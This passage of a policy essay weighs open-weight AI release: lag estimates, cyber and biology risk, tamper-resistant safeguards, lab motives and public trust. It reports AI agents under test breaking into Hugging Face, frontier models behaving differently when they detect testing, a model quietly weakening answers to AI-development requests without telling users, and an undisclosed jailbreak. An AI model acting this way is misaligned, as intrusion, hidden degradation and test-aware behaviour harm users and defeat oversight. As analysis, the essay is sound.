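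Every developer can argue that its release adds little danger beyond the open models already available, but small increases compound. If each release is 3 percent more dangerous than the one before, forty releases more than triple the danger, even though no single release looks reckless. Comparing an open release with closed models raises a different problem, because a closed model may have the same knowledge but refuse to help, or its developer may notice the misuse and cut off the customer. How much danger an open release adds then depends on how well those protections work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

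### What changes when the weights are out

AISI warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because developers can't recall or monitor released weights. The institute also relies on open weights for part of its safety research. Researchers who have the weights can study how the model arrives at an answer. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed labs regularly retire models that scientists have published results about.

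Open weights don't show what data the developer used to train the model. Researchers need to know this to trace a bias to its source or check whether the model had seen the test questions in training. Access to the weights also makes scrutiny possible, but somebody still has to do it.

Developers also lose less control over the largest open models than over small ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's suggested setup for running it uses 64 or more specialised chips. A petty criminal would therefore have to rent K3 from a hosting company, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could cooperate with these hosts on monitoring. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used.

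A hostile government can buy its own chips. The protection is also temporary, since small models improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a finding from August 2025 on its *Open-weight models* page that models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year.

### Patches and vaccines

The balance between attack and defence may be very different in software and biology. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the correction to millions of machines at almost no cost, after which attackers can't use that flaw on those machines. A model that is very good at finding flaws could make the world safer if defenders use it first and fix the flaws it finds.

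How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly owners fix vulnerable machines. Suppose they fix half of the remaining ones every two months. If defenders get a model four months before attackers do, a quarter of the machines will still be vulnerable when attackers get it. If halving the number takes a year, as it might in hospitals with old equipment, 79 percent will still be vulnerable.

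Real software is often closer to the slow case. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open model could exploit security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. Weaknesses in encryption can take far longer to repair, because replacing it in banks, phones and government offices is a much bigger job than updating a browser. In a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, and they support a faster move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. It helped that the labs had not yet released the models, because defenders could start work before the public had access.

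In biology, a head start of a few months would not be enough, Amodei argued in July, because vaccines take too long. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took almost a year from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations. Nobody can develop a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, so defenders could use a head start only for general protection, such as screening orders for genetic material or stockpiling masks. Open models may help scientists design vaccines faster, but they don't speed up clinical trials or manufacturing much. Someone could therefore consistently support publishing a model that excels at finding software flaws and oppose publishing one that is equally good at virology.

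### How far open models trail

The length of the head start depends on the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this lag for Epoch AI using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They then averaged the number of days between the two dates.

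The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark scores. The lag is four months if an open model counts as level when it beats the earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, and six months if its best estimate has to be strictly higher. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

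Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why these figures probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed labs also don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledged that its data were imperfect and that private testers may run open models through outside hosts that degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

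A general index can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. AISI's July study measured cyber ability directly with two tests. The first had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In the second test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on its own against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated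 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the study compares models but doesn't show how they would do against a well-protected company.

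Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, from a Lyptus Research study that drew on 291 tasks and ten security professionals. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. A model's general and cyber lags can differ widely. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed frontier overall when its weights came out, but the British and American government testers had found it well behind the leading closed models in cyber ability.

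Both sides of the debate can cite a lag of a few months between closed and open models. If an ability that only closed labs have in January is free to download by July, a law against American open releases mostly changes who publishes it. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one in early December, so such a law would not have affected the best open model.

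AISI sees the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. On that view, a shorter lag is a reason for more urgency, and even an extra two months would be valuable in software. The lag can also change. The chip rules and the labs' defences against distillation seem to have delayed Chinese models this autumn. But the lag can't protect anyone indefinitely, so a policy that relies on it has to include something for defenders to do in the meantime.

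### Safeguards that survive release

Much of the disagreement would disappear if developers could build a safeguard that stays in the model after release. The usual safeguard, training the model to refuse, is easy to undo because it leaves the knowledge in place. AISI's testers had little need to undo it, because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro showed little resistance and Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

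Data filtering is done before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool.

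Data filtering also depends on sorting an enormous amount of text correctly. Modular training tolerates more sorting mistakes. In the version that Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tested in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), text labelled as sensitive changes only a reserved part of the model's parameters, which the developer deletes before release. The researchers used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. In principle, a lab could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved biologists and publish the model without the reserved part. That would be close to what both sides say they want, but the experiments used small models, and the results may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

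Both methods suit cybersecurity less well than biology. A developer can leave virology out of a model and still have a good programming assistant, but finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it. The safeguards that survive release therefore look most promising in biology, which is also where a head start helps least. But they would withhold the same knowledge from honest biologists as from attackers.

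### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and both sides took the incident as support for their position. On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies to promote open models as tools for defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* quotes its argument that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own machines are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most". Hugging Face had been in that position when closed models refused to analyse the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

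Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called that overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his reply that attackers move faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous abilities at all. Axios described the break-in as a live test of Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke released weights. It was at most an indirect test, since the models involved were closed and OpenAI could shut down its agents. Safety advocates worry about what happens when agents like these run on weights that nobody can withdraw.

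A closed model could also have done the work Hugging Face needed, if the lab had confirmed that Hugging Face was the victim and lifted the restrictions. It is uncertain whether labs would do this fast enough. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, complains that closed models sometimes block defensive work without making this clear, and considers that worse than an explicit refusal. The three work for Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, so they have reason to notice such failures and also an interest in cheaper models.

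### Between secrecy and release

Several proposals would give outsiders more access than closed labs do now without publishing every model at once. One is staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A lab today could first give a new model to people who maintain important software, then sell access, and publish the weights once the known software flaws were fixed. This approach suits software but works badly for biology, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen could still do so a year later. Staging also fails if someone else publishes an equally good model in the meantime, as students at Brown University did during GPT-2's staged release.

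Another option is to let selected researchers examine a model without giving them a copy to keep. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues considered how developers could get the benefits of open source in other ways. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), object that labs currently decide who gets access, what they may study and when access ends. They propose new public-interest institutions, funded by government, industry and philanthropists, with secure access to the internals of frontier models under rules that a lab couldn't change at will. These institutions would also train people who could advise governments without working for a lab.

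That would answer much of the complaint about secrecy. It would not help a startup that needs a cheap model or a company that needs one during an attack in the middle of the night. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that their proposal is a sketch. Funding is probably the hard part, since they want the institutions to do frontier research as well as check other people's.

Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release, which doesn't require deciding in advance whether openness is good. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would adjust the amount of testing to the model, with the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open model that exceeded the best closed ones. A fair test of an open model has to include what people could modify it to do. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one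 to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and this contributed to the decision to publish.

Such tests have become harder to trust because frontier models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. A regulator who demanded proof of no added risk would in practice ban open weights. If the regulator instead compared each model only with the last open release, nearly everything would be approved.

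The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggested a trade in October 2026. The labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, a lab that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they passed independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American open models instead of waiting for occasional releases, and hosting companies would compete to offer the models cheaply.

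The trade gives each side something it has asked for, which is rare in this dispute. But a lab that found the terms too demanding could forgo the protection and would not be bound. The Manhattan Institute also acknowledges that labs keep even old models closed partly because they fear distillation, and published weights would make copying easier. If a model failed its evaluation, its release would be delayed, so how much the public got would depend on the same unresolved question of how much added risk to accept.

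### Evidence that would change the argument

Supporters of open weights would have to reconsider if investigators traced a serious attack to an open model and could show that a closed developer would probably have stopped it. They should also reconsider if open models fell much further behind closed ones. With a three-year lag, withholding weights would allow enough time to replace weak encryption, and nobody could argue that the ability was about to become public anyway. The lesson that Nvidia drew from Hugging Face would be much less persuasive if closed labs reliably gave verified defenders an unrestricted model within an hour.

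People who want restrictions should worry less about biology if novices using a current open model with its refusals removed did no better in a laboratory than novices using a search engine, or if data filtering still worked in a frontier-sized model connected to the internet. In software, the relevant evidence is the number and cost of successful attacks after open models match the closed ones that alarmed AISI in April. If the damage didn't rise, defenders would either have used their head start well or not have needed it.

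Governments can learn about software risks from experience, because attacks happen constantly and most victims recover. In biology, they need results from trials and tests before an attack happens. The July letter asked for protections against demonstrated harms, but waiting for a demonstrated harm in biology could mean waiting for an epidemic.

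## How online communities and the press read the labs' motives

Few people can check for themselves whether a language model would help someone make a pathogen, so they have to rely on what others tell them. Many of those who know the models best work for the companies that sell them, so people judge a warning partly by who gives it.

### What a warning from an interested speaker is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when this is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. A neutral expert would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. In 100 such cases, the danger is real in 20, and the expert warns in 16 of those. It isn't real in the other 80, and she warns in 8 of those. So when she warns, the danger is real in 16 cases out of 24, and the reader should now put the chance at 67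 percent.

If 20 of 100 possible dangers were real, a company that gains from public worry might warn about 90 percent of the real ones and 60 percent of the others. It would then give 18 correct warnings and 48 false alarms, so only 27 percent of its warnings would be correct. This could happen without the company lying, because staff who honestly worry too much would raise the same false alarms.

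How much a warning should count depends on how much more likely it is when the danger is real than when it isn't. It is eight times as likely for the expert and one and a half times as likely for the company. The ratio can be much higher for someone who loses money by speaking. Such a person might warn in half the cases where the danger is real and in 2 percent of the cases where it isn't. He would stay silent about many real dangers, but his warning should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 20 percent to 86 percent.

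Even discounted for self-interest, the company's warning still raised the estimate of the danger a little, from 20 to 27 percent. A self-interested company's warning should make a danger seem less likely only if the company warns more often when there is nothing to fear. Readers also need to discount only the claims they must take on trust. If Britain's AI Security Institute repeats a lab's test and gets the same result, the lab's motives no longer matter to that result.

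The 60 percent figure represents how often a lab would warn of danger if there were none, but nobody knows the true rate. Critics think it is high and defenders think it is low, and both look for clues in how the labs have behaved.

### A dropped pledge

Critics often cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy first published in 2023, as a clue to the company's motives. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't provide those safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

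Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic pointed to the policy's achievements, which are real but don't answer his question. Its stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous content, had proved workable and had been running since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published similar policies within months of the first version.

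On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who worry about AI gather, many commenters saw the change as a broken promise. Some said that people at Anthropic had routinely let others believe the policy bound the company. Defenders pointed out that the text had always allowed revisions. One defender, an Anthropic employee, thought that following the old version would not have led to good outcomes. Another said the original plan had depended on governments turning such policies into law, which no longer looked likely.

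A similar complaint had appeared on the forum before. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of failing to meet its own requirements when it released Claude Opus 4, a model it classified as risky. A commenter quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold, and asked whether the company had technically kept its word.

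The critics are right that Anthropic dropped the pledge. That is weak evidence that the company exaggerates danger, since these critics think it takes danger too lightly, but better evidence about whether it keeps its promises. A company that won't stop unless its competitors stop is behaving as supporters of binding rules would expect, though a company that never meant to stop would behave the same way. Anthropic did delay training its next model in the autumn, when no pledge required it to.

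### The hidden limits on Fable 5

The second item did more damage among people who build AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on a paragraph in the card disclosing that Fable would weaken its answer, without telling the user, if it detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. But for cybersecurity and biology, it openly passed the request to a less powerful model.

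Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The estimate didn't calm critics. A user who can't tell which answers the limits weakened has reason to doubt all of them.

On X, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, then at a think tank and soon to join OpenAI, wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that safety talk was hype to justify monopoly. According to Goldman, experts who usually sided with Anthropic on safety also criticised the policy, as did a former Anthropic employee who had co-led the company's work on automating science.

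Some well-known users praised Fable without defending the hidden limits. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, was the most favourable, but even he found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter defended the restriction, arguing that it would hinder almost nobody who used the model for ordinary coding. Another insisted that people at Anthropic sincerely believe what they say about danger. Critics there also made errors, including the claim that SB 1047 would have banned the open release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the bill's final text did not do.

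A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It didn't remove them.

Anthropic's hidden restriction fits the accusation better than anything else in the labs' record, because the company gave a safety reason for a limit that affected people who might compete with it. Anthropic said the restriction avoided speeding up those most willing to break its terms of service. There is a case for hiding a safeguard, since an attacker who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the question, but the same secrecy would work just as well against a competitor. In the company's favour, it disclosed the limits itself and ended the secrecy within a day.

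### The statement on open weights

Many readers no longer trusted Amodei's motives by 27 July, when he denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged the suspicion, writing on Anthropic's website that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

dsebastien, in *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)*, a set of public notes, summarises the reaction on Hacker News as unkind. The most common argument there was that Anthropic's real advantage is privileged access to chips, so limits on other people's models are commercial and safety is only the packaging. The writer of the notes was more careful. He thought the denial was technically true but that every one of Amodei's proposals left open models less room, and he doubted that anyone in the thread could settle whether this was principle or self-interest.

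The suspicion predated the statement. In December 2025, a Hacker News user called kouteiheika wrote that the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise AI and leave everyone else with a "lobotomized and heavily censored version". That fear is about what would happen if the labs got their way, regardless of what they privately believe.

Defenders of closed weights also posted, usually without defending Anthropic. In July 2026 a user called adahn set out the familiar safety case for closed weights, including the ability to monitor misuse and withdraw a dangerous model. Someone who trusted open-source code more than proprietary code replied, and neither of them mentioned what anyone stood to gain.

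Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, also addressed the argument itself. He strongly believes AI may soon be very dangerous, and he agreed with parts of Amodei's statement, but he considers open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab while its staff test a new model, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If he is right, testing a model before release could come too late to prevent such an accident.

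The computer scientist Artzi (2026) wrote in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had taken over the discussion. He added that participants sometimes seemed to keep it shallow on purpose to avoid exposing inconvenient complications.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked who was leading the campaign against open models and answered that nobody had admitted to it. That may partly explain why Anthropic attracted so much anger. Hundreds of companies had signed a letter opposing the campaign, and Anthropic was the most conspicuous company that hadn't signed.

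### Who posts

Quotations from a few threads can't show what most users think, so larger studies are useful. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They collected 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and then read 134 posts and 2,270 comments closely.

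The members' reasons for preferring open models were mostly practical. A model on one's own machine keeps data private, refuses less often, and stays the same when a company changes its products. Some members, whom the researchers call purists, insist that a model isn't open source without its training data and code, or apply software licence rules strictly. Others welcome any useful model. Members also complained that open models are hard to set up and admitted that closed ones do some things better.

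These reasons concern what a lab can do to its customers, whatever its motives. Someone who switched to open models because a closed one might get worse without notice would see Fable's hidden limits as confirming that worry, even if Anthropic added them out of sincere fear.

The forum's members are far from representative of the public. They run their own models and would lose something if those models became illegal, so their opinions deserve some of the same scepticism as a lab's. In the threads that Lee and colleagues sampled, at least half of the 5,647 participants wrote only one comment, while a small core wrote many more. The researchers also chose the posts with the most comments, which probably favours posts that started arguments.

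Most posts on such sites attract little discussion, and the long, angry threads that journalists quote are exceptions. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) counted 2,195 Hacker News stories about open-source AI projects over two years and only 4,476 comments on them, about two per story.

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit more broadly in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, using 230,576 posts about generative AI written on 39 forums between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled 2,690 of the posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, with five people reading each one. The researchers used these labels to train and test programs that classified the rest. Trust was slightly more common than distrust throughout, with shifts around major model releases.

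People's most common reason for either attitude was their own experience of using the models. Opinions about the companies, a separate category, came up less often. Most posters were asking whether ChatGPT had got their homework right, not discussing its maker's motives. So the study doesn't contradict the anger at Anthropic, but it suggests that the anger comes from a fairly small group who follow AI policy. The labels are also rough, since the researchers kept a post if at least three of the five readers agreed, and all five agreed on only a quarter of the posts kept. National surveys, which the next section covers, are a better guide to public opinion.

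### OpenAI's turn away from openness

The critics' oldest complaint is about OpenAI, which published GPT-2 in full in 2019 but kept GPT-3 on its own servers a year later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since conceded part of the complaint. When asked on Reddit about releasing model weights, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't their highest priority (Willison, 2025).

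He wrote this about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. That August, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and in July 2026 it signed the letter in favour of open weights. The critics are right that OpenAI became less open, but it has since partly reopened. The timing suggests that competition contributed to the change, though the safety tests on gpt-oss also played a part.

### Warnings and product launches

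Critics also complain that the labs' warnings come at convenient moments. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic filed confidentially to go public and, days later, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The article mentions a long-standing charge of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by saying how dangerous it is. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after the filing. It had at first called models of that class too dangerous to release, then said that new safeguards made a public version safe enough.

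Critics who say the labs time their warnings to launches and funding rounds cite correct dates, but the dates are weak evidence because the labs announce things so often. If a lab had a launch or a funding round every four weeks, a warning published on a random day would have about an even chance of falling within a week of one. To show that a lab times its warnings, a critic would have to list all of them and find that they cluster around launches more than would be expected by chance.

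It also isn't clear that the warnings help sales. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), published in *Fortune*, argued that Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem was itself a problem. His warnings deserve more weight if they put customers off, because he would then be speaking against his own interest, and less if they work as advertising. Both views of their effect on customers appear in the business press, but neither comes with sales figures.

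The *Financial Times* at least measured how much the companies talk about risk. In June 2026 it counted words in the official statements, social media posts and articles that Anthropic and Amodei had published that year, and did the same for OpenAI and Altman. Digital Today reports the results:

| | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Terms about risk, regulation and safety, per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 |
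| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

Anthropic used such terms about eight times as often as OpenAI, but some of the difference comes from its products. Anthropic's Mythos model became famous for finding vulnerabilities, which in computer security are flaws in software, so a sentence that praises Mythos can count as talk of danger. The count also can't show which company describes the risk more accurately. If their models are about equally dangerous, either Anthropic talks about risk too much or OpenAI talks about it too little.

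### How the press frames a motive

Journalists have to choose which facts to put in a story, and the choice can steer readers even if every fact is true. The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard definition of this practice, called framing, in 1993. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A story about an AI bill can present the problem as a dangerous technology or as a greedy company, and each version points to a different remedy.

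Studies of newspaper coverage of AI have mostly examined which topics and sources appear. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by J. Scott Brennen and two colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined 760 British articles from the first eight months of 2018. It reported that nearly 60 percent dealt with companies' products and announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Another study found that American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither counted how often journalists attribute a company's policy to its pursuit of profit. Birhane and colleagues used a more recent sample of Reuters stories, but they were looking for instances of capture.

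News reports and opinion columns can treat motives very differently, as coverage of the July letter shows. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) briefly summarises the letter's argument and explains that the White House was debating restrictions because of Chinese models. It makes no moral judgement and proposes no remedy. But it introduces Anthropic as a "closed model maker", which indicates what the company has at stake, without mentioning that open models help Nvidia sell chips. Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout and quoted Amodei's denial near the top of its story.

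The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* contains every element of Entman's definition of framing. It describes the problem as a few executives possibly controlling AI, and the cause as Anthropic's wish to stop competitors from learning from its models. It treats Anthropic's talk of safety as a performance and recommends leaving open models alone. The column reports Amodei's denial but calls his real motives "considerably more self-serving". It doesn't discuss what the companies that signed the letter would gain.

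The column's best evidence is Fable's hidden limits, but it gets some of the facts about them wrong. It dates Anthropic's reversal to July instead of June. It says researchers discovered the limits, which Anthropic had disclosed in the system card. It also concludes that security researchers must now turn to open models, although the hidden limits applied to AI development and the limits on cybersecurity had been visible from the start. These errors don't make the charge about motive false, but they make the affair seem worse than it was.

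Opinion columns are supposed to take a side, and one event can't show how the press behaves in general. The outlet also doesn't reliably indicate whether a column will focus on a lab's motives or its proposals. Techdirt's column on the same letter mentions that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, but is mostly about what Amodei's proposals would do.

### Whether talk of motives changes minds

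Psychologists have tested how much readers care about a speaker's interests, though not with AI labs. In 2018 Ralph Barnes and four colleagues published two experiments, with 439 students and 199 other adults, in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*. Participants read scientific claims, each with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief in a claim as much as attacks on the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered it as much as an allegation of fraud.

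That is a larger discount than the arithmetic above would justify. A fraud's claims are worthless as evidence, but someone with a conflict of interest can still be right and often has good evidence. The result may not fully apply to Amodei or Altman. People expect scientists to be disinterested, so a hidden conflict surprises them, but they already know that the head of an AI company sells AI.

Equally old research found the opposite effect. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so, when he argued for stronger ones. Readers seem to give a statement against interest the extra weight it deserves, provided they recognise it as one. People disagree about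 whether the labs' statements are against their interest.

### The access ban of June 2026

One event gave fairly direct evidence that a lab's warnings can cost it money. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company shut off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

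The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models, so a lasting restriction could hurt the whole American AI industry.

Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, thought Amodei had brought the ban on himself through fearmongering, according to Digital Today. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected institutions because of its capabilities, and shortly before the ban Amodei had published a long post arguing that regulators were moving too slowly. Officials who wanted a reason to restrict the models could therefore cite Anthropic's own statements.

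Anthropic's warnings could even help the government in court. An essay on Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. The government might argue that it does, because users can distill a model from its answers, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs do this. The essay also finds problems with that argument, since under the export rules "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release.

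The ban has at least two other explanations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so Jassy had little reason to want to ruin the company. Sacks said that Anthropic had played down the problem and that the government acted reluctantly. Anthropic replied that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model.

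The EFF saw the ban as part of a campaign of retaliation against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon had then declared the company a supply-chain risk. But the EFF, which had complained of fearmongering over GPT-2, also said that Anthropic had itself contributed to public anxiety about Mythos.

All three explanations can be true at once. The jailbreak best explains the timing, the quarrel with the Pentagon may explain the severity, and years of warnings made the official reason easier to believe. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation mattered.

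Critics could also call Anthropic inconsistent, because at about the same time it was asking for a law that would let the government block models. But that law would depend on independent tests, and Anthropic says this order was based on a single jailbreak.

The ban should affect how people read Amodei's later warnings, though it doesn't show that his earlier ones were sincere, since he may have expected those to do his company no harm. When he asked the industry to slow down in September, he knew that officials might respond to a warning by taking his best product off the market. That risk might make a company less willing to warn. If it would warn 80 percent of the time when the danger was real and 30 percent when it wasn't, its warning would raise the reader's estimate in the earlier illustration from 20 percent to 40 percent, instead of to 27. A critic can reply that the ban lasted only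 three weeks and that Amodei may have expected the next rule to hurt his competitors more, in which case readers have as much reason as before to doubt his warnings.

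## What surveys show about trust in AI developers

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and an even larger majority wants those companies to meet safety standards. Distrust alone doesn't show what people think of the rules. A critic could read it as agreement that the labs' warnings are a ploy, but someone who distrusts a company may also conclude that it needs stricter rules.

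### Companies, and the government that would regulate them

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has some of the best figures, because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling instead of taking volunteers. From 17 to 23 February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" and in the U.S. government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Pew had also asked Americans both questions in August 2024.

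| Confidence, percent of adults | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Some | 24 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Not too much or none | 59 | 59 | 62 | 67 |
| Not sure | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Confidence in companies barely changed in eighteen months, while confidence in the government fell, and more people doubted the government than the companies. Party politics probably explains part of the fall. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so some people who say they don't trust the government to regulate AI may mean the current administration.

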